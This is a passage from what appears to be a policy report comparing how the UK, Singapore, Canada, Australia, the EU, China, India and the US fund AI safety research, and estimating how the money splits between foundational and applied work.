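These measures total £479 million. News reports gave higher figures, first more than £600 million and later more than £700 million, because the wider package also includes spending such as investment in British AI companies and an academy for chip designers. *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stan, 2026) described the £600 million as a package "for AI security", but only about two-thirds of it fits that description.

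The Treasury's announcement gives no period for any of the first five sums, which is odd because other items in the same package have one. The AI Economics Institute, for example, will receive £23 million over three years (Stan, 2026, *UK AI cyber defence gets £130m in the Chancellor’s £600m+ package*).

The effect on AISI's annual budget of £60 million depends on how many years the £120 million covers. If it covers the three financial years from April 2027 to March 2030, it will add £40 million a year and raise the annual budget to £100 million. If AISI has to spend it all in one year, its budget will triple to £180 million and then fall back. Spread over ten years, the money would increase the budget by only a fifth. Three-year funding would suit an institute that needs to recruit experts, since few people would leave a well-paid job at an AI company for a post that might end after a year.

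AISI is the only body on the list whose main job is to study and reduce the risks of AI systems. It gets a quarter of the £479 million, and its share will pay for testing and standards as well as research. The Agentic Security Unit deals with a closely related danger, but its task is to detect and respond to runaway agents rather than to study what causes them. It will still need research. Reliable ways to recognise an agent that is hiding its actions would help the unit a great deal, and the Alignment Project's first priority question is close to this problem.

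The two cyber measures, worth £130 million together, mainly use AI to protect ordinary computer systems. They may be a very good use of public money. In October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told the BBC that AI had uncovered 500 previously unknown security holes in public-sector systems, as Stan reported. Repairing these holes leaves fewer for an attacker's AI to exploit, but engineers don't learn how to make an AI agent safe by doing it. The government's £25 million challenge fund could produce that knowledge if some companies develop defences for agents themselves, though its stated purpose is broader.

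Biosecurity is harder to classify. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) says that the lab will begin by detecting new threats earlier and speeding up the development of vaccines and treatments. These would help against a natural epidemic as much as against a pathogen designed with a chatbot's help. The lab could therefore reduce the harm from misuse of AI without making any model less willing or able to assist. AISI tests the models themselves for dangerous biological knowledge. The two kinds of work complement each other, but vaccine research reveals little about what the next model can do.

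### Credits, compute and cash

The Cabinet Office announced the lab with "up to £300mn of government funding and company commitments". Only the government's £100 million is cash. OpenAI has promised £100 million in computing and model credits, along with access to its most capable relevant models. Anthropic has promised up to £100 million in model credits, access and technical support. The lab will be an independent non-profit, and the government hopes philanthropists will add to its funds.

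A credit is worth less than the same amount of cash to most laboratories, because they can spend it only with the company that issued it and can't use it to pay a virologist or buy a freezer. It may also cost the donor much less than its face value. Suppose a company charges £1 for use of a model that costs it 40p to provide. Credits worth £100 million at that price would cost the company at most £40 million, and less if the lab didn't use them all. The company may also gain a long-term customer, since a lab that has built its tools around one model may keep paying for it after the credits run out.

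Credits can still be valuable, because analysing large amounts of biological data with the best models is expensive, and access to versions that companies don't offer to the public may be impossible to buy. Having two large suppliers instead of one should also make it easier for the lab to compare their models or to leave one of them. If the lab published how many credits it used each year, outsiders could at least judge how much of the promised £200 million turned into research.

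Ten days before the Treasury's announcement, Nvidia made an even larger pledge to British safety research: computing power that it values at $250 million over five years, or about $50 million a year. According to Dina (2026), in *Nvidia commits $250M of compute to UK AI safety research*, none of it was under contract at the time, and Nvidia had yet to choose the providers or agree commercial terms. The computing will come from Nvidia's cloud partners and run on its chips, so some of the donation will return to Nvidia.

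Most of the computing will go to the wider British safety community, and the rest to Imperial College London and two labs, BOLD and SOFAIR. The research is meant to cover secure AI agents, the security of open models and defences against threats, using some of Nvidia's own software. These are mostly applied subjects, although the two labs exist mainly for foundational work on new kinds of AI. Whether the pledge adds to safety research at the labs will depend on how strictly someone checks what they use the computing for. EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Commits $250 Million in Compute for U.K. AI Safety Research* (2026) also lists five British start-ups in which Nvidia plans to invest, but they work on subjects such as drug discovery and quantum computing, so their success would not show whether the safety pledge had worked.

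If Nvidia delivers, British safety researchers could receive about £37 million worth of computing a year, more than the Alignment Project awarded in its first round. University groups that have lacked the machines to study large models may soon have access to them but not enough money for salaries, because graduate students will still need grants to live on.

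## How do Singapore, Canada, Australia, the European Union and China fund it?

Singapore's national AI research plan lists fundamental and applied research under separate headings, but the government doesn't say how much each receives. Canada publishes more about its safety spending, and in September 2026 it promised one non-profit organisation more than it had committed to its whole AI safety institute. Australia has a small new institute, the European Union (EU) funds safety research through many separate calls for proposals, and China publishes no national total.

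### Singapore's billion

In January 2026 Singapore's Ministry of Digital Development and Information (MDDI) announced more than 1 billion Singapore dollars (S$1 billion) for public AI research over five years, from 2025 to 2030. According to MDDI's *Singapore Invests Over S$1 billion in National AI Research and Development Plan* (2026), the plan has three parts:

- **Fundamental research.** New research centres will work on responsible AI, AI that uses fewer resources, new methods of building AI, and general-purpose AI.
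- **Applied research.** This part is meant to help industry adopt AI, and to support its use in fields such as health and manufacturing.
- **Talent.** The government will train people at every stage from before university to professorships, and bring in researchers from abroad.

Lee (2026) reported in *Singapore to invest $1 billion over 5 years* that the S$1 billion for AI comes from two broader national research plans. The later plan, RIE2030, covers every field of science and is worth S$37 billion, according to CNA's *Singapore steps up efforts to turn research into real-world impact* (2026). Adding the two figures would therefore count some of the money twice. The AI funding comes to about S$200 million a year, up from about S$100 million a year in the government's first round, which totalled more than S$500 million for 2019 to 2023.

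Singapore places responsible AI under fundamental research, which has some advantages. In *Opening Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo at Singapore AI Research Week*, Teo (2026) said the new centres will belong to public research institutions and work on "long-term, difficult questions". She also wants them to share their discoveries openly. This is close to what the spillover argument recommends. There will be fewer of these centres than the 60 or more AI centres that technology firms have set up in Singapore with government help, but each will get more money. A researcher who needs five years to study why models fail should do better there than in a programme that expects a product.

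The disadvantage is that applied safety work has no obvious place in the plan. The applied part aims to get more organisations to use AI, so a team that wants to find out whether a hospital's chatbot gives dangerous advice would have to present its work as a way to increase adoption. Responsible AI also shares the fundamental part with three other priorities, which mostly concern making AI cheaper or more capable. When Teo explained that part of the plan, she spoke at length about AI's energy and water use and gave responsible AI one sentence. Her emphasis is understandable, because Singapore has little spare land or power for data centres, but it doesn't suggest that responsible AI will get the largest share.

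### "We generally do not disclose precise allocations"

In February 2026, He Ting Ru, a member of parliament, asked the ministry how it would divide the S$1 billion among the three parts, and on what principles. MDDI (2026) answered in writing that "we generally do not disclose precise allocations", so that it could respond to new opportunities and changing needs. It said it relied instead on sound processes and experts' judgement.

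The ministry has good reason to stay flexible and not fix the shares in advance, because AI changes quickly and a published split would give each group of recipients a share to defend. But at the end of each year it could publish how the government divided its spending, without committing itself for the next. Singapore already publishes figures for some AI research. In June 2026 the National Research Foundation, which administers the national research plans, announced the first eight projects in a S$120 million programme that uses AI to speed up scientific discovery (NRF (2026)).

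If the government split the S$1 billion equally among the three parts, and the fundamental part equally among its four priorities, responsible AI would get about S$83 million over five years, or S$17 million a year. Nothing suggests that the government did this, and the public documents are also consistent with a figure three times as high or a tenth as much.

### Singapore's AI safety institute

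A firmer figure is available for the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University, which serves as Singapore's AI safety institute together with a government agency, the Infocomm Media Development Authority. The centre has a S$50 million public grant that began in October 2022, according to the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *About Us*. When the government announced the grant, The Edge Markets reported that it would cover five years. That averages about S$10 million a year, and the government will have to decide on new funding by around October 2027.

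The S$50 million pays for everything the Digital Trust Centre does, not only its work as the safety institute. That includes helping companies develop products, giving businesses a place to try out ways of sharing data, and training 100 researchers. The centre already had the grant when it became the safety institute. The S$10 million a year is therefore an upper limit on what this grant provides for AI safety, but the Infocomm Media Development Authority may add staff and money of its own.

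Most of the institute's work is applied. It tests whether models remain safe and fair in languages other than English, and it worked with South Korea's institute to study whether AI agents leak data while doing routine tasks. It also studies social effects, such as people becoming emotionally dependent on AI. The language work is a good use of public money because developers earn little from languages with few speakers, so they have little reason to check their safeguards in those languages, and a bigger country's institute would be unlikely to do it either.

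### Canada's institute and its two streams

Canada set up its AI safety institute in November 2024 with C$50 million over five years. That was about 2% of a C$2.4 billion package for AI in the same year's budget, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada launches Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024). The institute's research has two streams. In one, researchers propose their own projects to the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), a research charity that the government pays to run the stream. In the other, the government chooses the projects, such as cybersecurity research or joint work with other countries' institutes, and its National Research Council carries them out.

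CIFAR (2024) put its own share at C$27 million. If that came out of the C$50 million, it left C$23 million for the National Research Council's projects and the office that runs the institute. The two streams differ in who picks the research questions, which is a poor guide to whether the research is foundational or applied. Researchers who choose their own questions often choose fundamental ones, but the government calls CIFAR's stream "applied and investigator-led", and the projects are mixed. iNFOnews' *Safety institute announces research projects as global focus shifts to AI adoption* lists some of the first ten. Yoshua Bengio leads one on the hidden reasons behind language models' decisions, which is use-inspired basic research. Another team is building a tool to detect foreign interference, which is applied.

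The first ten projects received C$100,000 each. *A Year of Impact for AI Safety in Canada* (Davidson, 2026) reports that CIFAR had awarded C$2.4 million to 12 projects by the end of 2025, so the other two apparently shared about C$1.4 million. The year's total was 9% of the C$27 million, less than the C$5.4 million a year that even spending over five years would require. A slow first year is normal for a programme that has to appoint a committee and find applicants in a small field.

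The grants were also small. C$100,000 might pay a postdoctoral researcher for about a year, and the average grant from the UK's Alignment Project was about eight times as large. BetaKit's *Canada’s AI safety institute pledges $1 million to UK counterpart* reported that Canada also promised the Alignment Project C$1 million, as much as the first ten Canadian projects received in total. Small grants can be a sensible way to find out who has good ideas, provided those people can then get larger ones.

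*Canadian AI Safety Institute aims to build community of researchers* (Lowey, 2025) reports that CIFAR's programme began with known and emerging risks rather than the possibility that a far more intelligent AI could threaten humanity's survival. Its subjects include deepfakes, discrimination, inaccurate answers and cyberattacks, although Davidson also mentions the loss of human control over AI systems. Despite the institute's name, this mixture fits responsible AI research better than AI safety research.

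In June 2026 the Canadian government promised the institute another C$50 million to help it track new risks, do technical research and evaluate AI models openly (Government of Canada, *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*). The strategy doesn't give a period for the funding, so the institute's annual budget might double or rise by much less. The strategy also includes C$130 million for turning AI research into businesses (McLauchlan, 2026, *National AI institutes get funding and talent boost from AI strategy*). The government again uses the trust argument, presenting safety as a condition for adoption.

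### One large bet

Three months later the Canadian and German governments made a much bigger commitment, of up to C$300 million, to a single organisation, LawZero (LawZero (2026)). LawZero is a non-profit in Montréal that Bengio founded in June 2025. Canada's part is C$150 million and Germany's is €100 million, according to Yoon (2026), in *Canada is investing $150M to make AI safer. Will it work?*. The total is a ceiling, though some headlines left out the words "up to". In February the two countries had signed a declaration that named LawZero's work as a possible area for cooperation, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* (2026).

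LawZero is building what it calls "Scientist AI", a system that would monitor AI agents and keep them within limits. It would be trained to explain and predict, without goals of its own, so that it could assess whether an agent's next action is likely to do harm. Riehl (2026) reported in *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* that the money will pay for more researchers, an office in Berlin and computing infrastructure in Canada.

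Canada's C$150 million is one and a half times its total commitment to its AI safety institute and more than sixty times what CIFAR awarded in 2025. The same money could have funded 1,500 grants of C$100,000, but no university team could train a new kind of AI model with a grant that size. If the approach is promising, it needs funding at this scale, and a company that makes its money from agents has less reason to try a design without them.

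Two governments have put most of their visible safety money behind one idea, which is risky. If a system can't be both good enough at prediction to supervise the best agents and reliably free of goals, much of that money will have gone to a method nobody uses. Some of the value would remain, because the researchers would have learned a good deal and the computers would still be usable. Canada could reduce the risk by releasing the money in stages as LawZero meets technical goals, and by paying someone else to try to break the system.

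LawZero became a non-profit to be "insulated from market and government pressures", but accepting C$300 million from two governments makes it harder to stay insulated from government pressure. Neither government sells a leading AI model, so they have less to lose from bad news than a developer would, but both want domestic industries. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, praised the investment for strengthening the country's "sovereign AI capacity". LawZero will get its computing through two Canadian data-centre companies, Hypertec and 5C, so part of the money announced for AI safety will also support Canadian data centres.

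The project is hard to place on a scale from foundational to applied because LawZero needs both kinds of work, and its spending would be hard to divide between them. Finding out whether an AI system can predict harm without having goals is foundational research with a use in mind. Building a working monitor for commercial agents is closer to what the OECD calls experimental development.

### Australia

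Australia started later than Canada or Singapore. The federal government announced an AI Safety Institute in November 2025. The following month, in its National AI Plan, it committed A$29.9 million to set up the institute in early 2026. The institute's main tasks are to test AI systems, monitor new risks and advise existing regulators in areas such as privacy and consumer protection. This is mostly applied work, and some of it is advice rather than research. Australia also has a small part in more foundational work through its contribution to the Alignment Project.

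Australia funded responsible AI research before it set up its safety institute. In 2019 the Australian Research Council awarded A$31.8 million over seven years to a centre that studies automated decisions and their effects on society, slightly more than the government has since committed to the institute. Lawyers and social scientists do much of the centre's work. In Adelaide, the national science agency CSIRO, the state government and the city's university set up the Responsible AI Research Centre at the end of 2024, with about A$20 million over four years. Its researchers work on misinformation, on AI that behaves safely in the physical world, and on systems that can explain their actions.

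The Adelaide centre combines national, state and university money, so counting all of it as federal spending would overstate the federal contribution. The centre also combines foundational and applied research. For example, a team that wants a robot to explain why it stopped may need to do foundational research on how machines learn about cause and effect before it can produce an explanation useful to a factory worker.

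### The European Union

The EU's main research programme, Horizon Europe, started with a budget of about €95.5 billion for 2021 to 2027, covering research in every field from cancer to farming. It has no single budget for AI safety. The European Commission, the EU's executive, publishes work programmes that describe hundreds of topics, and groups of universities, companies and institutes from several countries compete for funding under each one.

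Some of the winners are "networks of excellence", which do research together, exchange staff and train doctoral students. TAILOR began in 2020 with €12 million from Horizon Europe's predecessor. It brought together more than fifty organisations to work on the scientific foundations of trustworthy AI, particularly on combining systems that learn from data with systems that reason by explicit rules. ELSA, which began in 2022, studied safe and secure AI, including how to protect models against attacks and train them without exposing private data. ENFIELD covers trustworthy AI and AI that uses less energy.

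If fifty organisations in a network share €12 million over four years, each gets an average of €60,000 a year, about the cost of one researcher. That is too little to run a large experiment on a leading model, so a network is a poor way to fund one. The benefit has to come from the connections between partners, and it is greatest for universities in countries with few AI specialists.

Horizon Europe gives more detail than Singapore's plan about the kinds of research it funds. The Commission labels most topics as either "research and innovation actions", which look for new knowledge or test whether a new technology could work, or "innovation actions", which produce prototypes and demonstrations. The EU can pay all the direct costs of the first kind but usually only 70% of a company's costs for the second, reasoning that the company expects to profit. For many topics, the Commission also specifies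 how mature the technology should be at the end of the project, on a scale from 1 (scientists have observed the basic principles) to 9 (the system works in real use).

Someone could pick out the AI topics about safety and add up their budgets by label, but the result would be rough because a research and innovation action can be either basic or applied research in the OECD's sense. A topic on medical AI may also require trustworthiness in one sentence and better diagnoses in the rest. The Commission could publish the split itself if it marked how much of each project concerned safety, as it already does for climate spending.

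The EU funds its most foundational research through the European Research Council, which has about €16 billion of the Horizon Europe budget. Researchers choose their own subjects, and the council's panels judge proposals on scientific quality alone. The council can fund a mathematician studying why neural networks generalise, but it reserves no money for that question. This has the same drawback as NSF's general programmes, where safety proposals compete with proposals on all other subjects.

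The European AI Office, which enforces the EU's rules for general-purpose AI models, funds applied work. In 2025 it invited bids for about €9 million of outside help with assessing dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Because this is a service contract, the office chooses the questions the contractors study. Germany alone has promised LawZero about eleven times as much money.

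Horizon Europe's last calls are for 2026 and 2027, although projects that win money in 2027 will run for several years afterwards. The EU starts a new programme in 2028. A research group that depends on a network will have to find out what the new programme offers before its grant ends, and AI safety is a newer field than physics or medicine, with fewer established funding categories to carry over.

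### China

The National Natural Science Foundation of China (NSFC), the country's main public funder of basic research, has a long-running research plan on "explainable and generalisable" AI methods. The plan supports work on why deep learning succeeds, on new methods that are easier to understand, and on applying AI to scientific problems. Explaining a model's decisions could help researchers find dangerous behaviour, but making AI generalise to more tasks mostly makes it more capable. Because the plan covers both aims, its total budget would not show how much China spends on safety, even if it were fully public.

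The foundation usually states in its calls for proposals how many projects it expects to support and how large a grant can be, so it is possible to estimate the size of a particular competition. Funding beyond these competitions is much harder to track, because Chinese researchers also get money from the science ministry's programmes, from provincial and city governments, and from laboratories that receive public funds as a block.

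Those laboratories may matter more than the grants. The state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory trains large models and studies their risks. In 2025, it and Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, published a framework for managing severe risks from advanced AI. A budget for the laboratory would cover its models as well as its safety work, much as an American AI company's total budget would. The Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance concentrates on safety. An association of existing organisations represents China's AI safety researchers abroad, a role that other countries give to a single institute.

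Language also complicates the classification, because the Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security". A programme on AI *anquan* might study whether a model can deceive its users, how to protect it from hackers, or how to stop it producing text that the government forbids. A model that refuses to discuss a banned political subject is more secure in the official sense, but most researchers elsewhere would not call that safety. Counting every *anquan* project as AI safety research would therefore overstate the amount, but dismissing them all as censorship would leave out serious work on robustness and alignment.

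### The sums in one currency

In 2024 India's government approved about 103.7 billion rupees over five years for the IndiaAI Mission and published a figure for each part, which Singapore's government would not do for its own funding. "Safe and trusted AI" got 204.6 million rupees, or 0.2%. The largest part, for computing power, got more than two hundred times as much.

The amounts below are approximate and in millions of US dollars. Singaporean amounts are converted at the exchange rate in The Nation's *Singapore to put more than US$779 million into public AI research* (2026), and Canadian amounts at the rate in Bloomberg's *Canada Funds Quantum Firms to Keep Them From Flocking to US* (2025). All are commitments, plans or estimates rather than audited spending.

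| Programme | US$ million | Period | Separate sum for safety? | Foundational and applied split published? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore, national AI research plan | Over 779 | 2025 to 2030 | No | No; the ministry declined to give one |
| Singapore, Digital Trust Centre | 39 | Five years from October 2022 | No; the grant also covers other digital trust work | No |
| Canada, AI safety institute, first commitment | 36 | Five years from 2024 | Yes | No; only CIFAR's share, about 20 |
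| Canada, AI safety institute, expansion | 36 | Not stated | Yes | No |
| Canada and Germany, LawZero | Up to 218 | Announced September 2026 | Yes | No; one organisation does both |
| Australia, AI Safety Institute | 20 | From early 2026 | Yes | No |
| EU, Horizon Europe | No total for safety | 2021 to 2027 | Only for some topics | By topic, not for safety as a whole |
| China | No national total | – | No | No |
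| India, "safe and trusted AI" | 2 | Five years from 2024 | Yes | No |
| UK, AISI, planned budget | 320 | April 2026 to March 2030 | Yes | No |
| UK, AISI, October 2026 addition | 160 | Not stated | Yes | No |
| US, all federal AI research | 4,191 | Fiscal 2025, estimated | No | No |
| US CAISI | 11 | Fiscal 2026 | Partly; the centre also promotes innovation | No |

The institutes are the easiest to compare because each has a stated sum and most have a stated period. The UK plans to spend about $80 million a year on AISI, roughly ten times as much as Canada's first commitment, which averages about $7 million a year, or Singapore's grant to its Digital Trust Centre, which averages about $8 million. But Singapore has only about six million people, so its grant is slightly larger per resident than the UK's spending. Both come to a little over a dollar per resident a year, compared with about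 18 cents for Canada's first commitment. Spending per resident is a reasonable measure of how much a country contributes to a shared problem, but the total matters more for the research itself, since a test or a training run costs the same in a small country as in a large one.

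## How much of the money goes to safety, and how is it split?

If a science agency has no budget line for AI safety, outsiders can estimate what it spends by going through its grants. They choose a set of grants, decide which ones count as safety research, and add up the money. If safety projects account for $12 million of a $100 million set, the share is 12%. The estimate depends on how safety is defined, who sorts the grants and, if the set is only a sample, which grants happen to be in it.

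### The Federation of American Scientists' study

The Federation of American Scientists used this method on NSF's computing directorate, which funds most of the agency's AI research, for fiscal years 2018 to 2022. Its researchers searched NSF's award database for terms such as "machine learning" and "computer vision", which returned about 1,000 grants a year. The search was deliberately broad, so many of these grants had little to do with AI. The researchers drew 100 at random from each year, read the titles and abstracts, and discarded those that weren't about AI. They gave each remaining grant a main research direction, and some a second or third.

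An estimated 10% to 15% of the directorate's AI money each year went to projects whose main aim was trustworthy AI. Counting projects with trustworthiness as a partial aim, the share was about 18% over the five years. Robustness received about 6% of the money, and interpretability and fairness about 2% each.

The study gives two sets of figures for the fourth category, research on protecting privacy. Privacy's share grew from 0.1% to about 5% according to the summary, but from under 1% to over 6% in the body of the text. Either increase would have raised the total by about five percentage points if the other three categories had held steady, yet the researchers saw no trend in the total.

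NSF was spending nearly $800 million a year on AI research, about $20 million (2.5%) of it through programmes dedicated to trustworthy AI. If the computing directorate's share held for all of NSF's AI spending, trustworthy AI would have received $80 million to $120 million a year, mostly through general programmes. The same share of all federal AI research would be around $500 million, but there is no good reason to expect medical or defence agencies to divide their money the way NSF's computing directorate does.

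These estimates cover trustworthy AI, which is much broader than AI safety. The study puts robustness and safety in a single category, so it doesn't show how much went to preventing serious harm. The search terms did not include "deep learning" or "neural network", so the study may have missed some grants. Its last fiscal year ended two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the results don't cover NSF's response to the systems most people now associate with AI.

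### How much could be chance?

Suppose that 60 of the 100 abstracts in a year's sample were about AI, that the sample's estimate for trustworthy AI was 12%, and that every grant was the same size. Sixty may be generous, since NSF as a whole funded only about 500 new AI projects in fiscal 2023, according to GovCIO Media's *NSF Funded 500 New AI Programs in 2023 With More to Come*. The standard error of a share *p* in a sample of *n* grants is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), so here it is √(0.12 × 0.88/60), or about 4.2 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either way, from roughly 4% to 20%.

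The change between two years is more uncertain than either year's figure, because it combines the uncertainty in both. If the true share had doubled from 8% to 16% between 2018 and 2022, comparing the two years' samples would have shown a statistically significant change only about a quarter of the time. So the lack of a visible trend is weak evidence that NSF's priorities stayed the same. The rise in privacy research is also uncertain, since 6% of 60 grants is only three or four grants.

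The average over all five years is more reliable. With 300 AI grants, the interval around 12% narrows to about 8% to 16%.

All this assumes equal grants, but real ones vary widely. In the first round of the AI Security Institute's Alignment Project, the largest grants were worth twenty times as much as the smallest. When a few large grants account for much of the money, the estimated share depends heavily on whether the sample includes them. Statisticians describe the loss of precision with an "effective sample size", which is the square of the total money divided by the sum of the squares of the individual grants. If 50 of the 60 grants were worth $300,000 each and the other ten were worth $1.5 million each, the total would be $30 million and the effective sample size would be about 33. The confidence interval would widen to roughly 1% to 23%.

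Each of the large grants in this example is 5% of the money, so one debatable classification can shift the split by more than interpretability's entire share. NSF has made awards of this size. The University of New Hampshire's *Learning Safe Policy from Human Demonstrations to Support Robot-Assisted Aging-in-Place* records a grant of $1,499,417 from August 2024 under NSF's programme for safe learning systems. One person might file the project under robustness because robots that help older people at home need to be safe, while another might reasonably call it an application of AI.

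A language model could now read all of the roughly 5,000 abstracts that the Federation's search returned, which would remove the sampling error. People would still disagree about what to count, but the researchers could run the model several times with different definitions and publish all the results. There seems to be no published count of this kind for NSF's AI grants.

### Counting papers instead

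*How much of ML research is about AI safety* (2026) used a language model to sort all 55,794 papers that three leading machine learning conferences accepted between 2019 and 2026. The model used each paper's title and abstract to put it in one of four classes: AI safety, truthfulness and reliability (which included explaining models' outputs), ethics and fairness, or general capabilities. Safety here meant mainly the risks from the most advanced models and from misaligned ones. Safety's share of papers rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 1.5% in 2023, 4.2% in 2024 and 8.3% in 2026, with one of that year's three conferences still to come.

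Nearly all of this large increase came after the Federation's study ended. Some of it may reflect a change in how researchers describe their work, because those writing about robustness in 2019 had no reason to mention advanced chatbots. The count also leaves out workshop papers, reports and blog posts, where much safety research appears.

*Still a drop in the bucket* covers far more papers. It comes from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a Georgetown University project that tracks research worldwide. The ETO trained a model to recognise AI safety articles, using a very broad definition, and found about 45,000 from 2018 to 2023, about 2% of all AI research. The annual number grew by 312% over that period. The count excludes articles without English titles and abstracts, so it misses work published solely in Chinese, and it includes some articles that aren't about safety.

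Even these large counts can change when someone updates the data. About 30% of the 45,000 articles, or roughly 13,500, had an American author. ETO's *AI safety* page, which covers 2019 to 2024, lists 11,829. Replacing 2018 with 2024 should have raised the number in a fast-growing field, so ETO has probably changed its data or its classification.

The three estimates overlap in time but measure different things.

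| Source | What it measures | Definition | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federation of American Scientists | AI grant money from NSF's computing directorate, fiscal 2018 to 2022 | Robustness, interpretability, fairness and privacy | 10% to 15% a year |
| ETO | AI articles worldwide, 2018 to 2023 | Anything commonly linked to AI safety or security | About 2% |
| *How much of ML research is about AI safety* | Papers at three conferences, 2019 to 2023 | Mainly risks from advanced or misaligned models | About 1% |
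| The same | Papers at two of those conferences, 2026 | The same | 8.3% |

Of the two figures, only the Federation's is about public money, and it covers one directorate of one agency more than four years ago. Without misquoting either figure, someone could use the 2% to argue that governments neglect safety or the 15% to argue the opposite.

Researchers thank their funders in their papers' acknowledgements, which could provide more information about public money. The conference study searched the full texts of about 2,300 safety papers for a list of organisations, programmes and funders in the safety field, and confirmed a connection for about 600. Open Philanthropy appeared in the acknowledgements of 120 papers, and the next most common philanthropic funder appeared in ten. But the search probably missed papers that thanked only a general science agency, because the list was limited to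 bodies connected with safety. In 2026 the search found a connection for 150 of 954 papers. Public agencies probably helped to pay for many of the other 804, and searching for names such as NSF and UKRI could give a rough idea of how many.

Acknowledgements in papers don't list funding amounts, and a team may thank three funders for a paper that only one of them paid for. The acknowledgements also appear a year or more after the funding.

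### What official categories leave out

The US government's spending categories come closest to an official figure for AI safety funding, but the National Science and Technology Council gives no dollar amount for its security and resilience priority. The categories with dollar amounts, such as cybersecurity and robotics, may also include AI safety work that nobody has counted separately.

An earlier federal report, published by NITRD in July 2024, listed 21 agencies in a table and marked each strategy to which an agency made some contribution. Eighteen agencies had a mark for "fundamental and responsible AI research" and eleven had one for safety and security. The table doesn't show spending, so a mark could stand for $100,000 or $100 million. The categories are also broad. Under fundamental and responsible research, NITRD describes a Census Bureau project that compares satellite images to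 find new housing. This is a sensible use of AI, but it is neither fundamental research nor research into making AI responsible.

Databases that combine grants from many agencies might support a wider estimate. Schoeberl and Dohmen's *Spurring Science* used one, Dimensions, to study how American agencies fund AI through competitive grants. A safety estimate built the same way would miss block grants, which don't pay for a specific project, and work government employees do themselves. That would exclude most of what US CAISI does and most of the budget of Britain's AISI.

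### Sorting eleven awards

The split between foundational and applied safety research is even less certain than the total. Singapore's government declined to publish its split, and the Federation categorizes funding by subject rather than by kind of research, so a robustness grant could fund either mathematical theory or improvements to a car.

NSF's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme is a good test case because NSF published a summary of all eleven projects that shared the first round's $10.9 million. In the placements below, a project is foundational if it seeks general understanding or methods, and applied if it is for a particular kind of system.

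| Lead universities | What the researchers planned | Placement |
|---|---|---|
| Wisconsin–Madison | Detect data unlike what a system saw in training | Foundational |
| Michigan, Arizona State and Ohio State | Theory and algorithms for safety in systems that learn from rewards | Foundational |
| Pennsylvania | A general framework with mathematical safety guarantees for such systems | Foundational |
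| Harvard | Mathematical assurances that generative AI will not stray from its intended behaviour | Foundational |
| Pennsylvania and Berkeley | Trade-offs between staying safe and learning in unknown environments | Foundational |
| Illinois and South Carolina | Let autonomous systems adapt to unexpected obstacles | Borderline |
| Nebraska–Lincoln and Augusta | Verify the safety of autonomous systems | Borderline |
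| UCLA and Illinois | Assess AI programs under various scenarios and enforce limits on their outputs | Borderline |
| Princeton | Monitor robots such as self-driving cars and intervene when necessary | Borderline |
| Virginia Tech and Berkeley | Keep power systems safe in rare events | Applied |
| Virginia | Stress-test existing software for self-driving cars | Applied |

The Nebraska project, NSF's *Foundations of Qualitative and Quantitative Safety Assessment of Learning-enabled Systems*, shows why some projects are hard to classify. Its title suggests foundational work, and its methods are meant to apply to many systems, but according to the abstract, the researchers will evaluate them on a set of small autonomous vehicles. On balance the project looks foundational, because the vehicles are only a test case for general methods. Princeton's monitor looks applied, because it is meant specifically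 for robots.

NSF didn't announce the amount for each project, so the simplest approach is to treat the amounts as equal. The foundational share is then nine out of eleven (82%) if all four borderline projects count as foundational, and five out of eleven (45%) if all four count as applied.

Changing the definition of "foundational" has an even larger effect. NSF described the programme's aim as "foundational research", which would make the foundational share 100%. A literal reading of the OECD's phrase "no particular application or use in view" could make it 0%, because every project is meant to make real systems safer. Unequal grants would also widen the range. If the four borderline projects had received $1.5 million each and the other seven $700,000 each, the foundational share of the money could be anywhere from 32% to 87% under the original rule.

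British grants give a very different result. The UK AI Security Institute's *Strengthening AI resilience* lists the 20 projects that won Systemic Safety Grants. They cover topics such as the oversight of language models in clinics, AI in judges' decisions, and safety in high-hazard industries. Only two look clearly foundational from their titles: an Oxford project on how AI should make hard choices, where neither option is better but the two aren't equally good, and an Edinburgh study of AI agents in competitive and cooperative games. Including a couple of borderline projects, such as one at King's College London on cooperation among AI agents, would raise the foundational share of projects from 10% to 20%.

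The ranges 10–20% and 45–82% do not overlap, so the comparison holds despite most disagreements about individual projects. Each programme's purpose largely determined what kind of research it funded. A reasonable estimate of a government's split might therefore start with its largest programmes and the money in each before considering borderline projects.

Deciding whether a project is safety research at all can be just as difficult. The UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* features three projects, including a Stanford team's attempt to make the results of AI training more predictable. The physicists Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli hope this will help developers steer models towards safer behaviour. They will also test whether a related change makes training faster and improves performance. The grant therefore funds foundational alignment research,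 but some of the work may also be capabilities research.

### A rough split from papers

The conference study also sorted its 2,328 safety papers by subject. Interpretability had the most papers (657), followed by training methods for alignment (457), defences against adversarial inputs (298) and red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave (286). Only 55 papers were about testing for dangerous capabilities, and nine were about controlling models that might be misaligned.

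If only interpretability and theoretical work on the nature of agents count as foundational, 29% of the papers are foundational. Including alignment training and scalable oversight (supervising models on tasks that people struggle to check) raises the share to 56%. The latter two subjects mix general theory with practical engineering, so the true share is probably between 29% and 56%. Some interpretability papers are applied too, for example when a team builds a tool for debugging one model.

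This split covers work funded by companies and philanthropists as well as by governments. It also favours the kind of research that conferences tend to publish. A government tester who spends a month checking whether a new model could help someone make biological weapons may never write a conference paper, and some of the findings may be too dangerous to publish. Applied work therefore probably makes up a larger share of public spending than of papers, at least in countries where a testing institute is the main safety funder.

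### What funders would have to publish

The Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, had trouble tracking federal AI research money even without trying to isolate safety. SCSP (2024) blamed "the absence of standardized, timely, and accurate reporting" and added that temporary budgets make it harder still to see where money goes. It counted more than 200 federal AI research programmes, so a full account would need the same few facts from each of them:

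- the abstract, period and total cost of every award, with the amount paid in each year and the contribution of any outside partner
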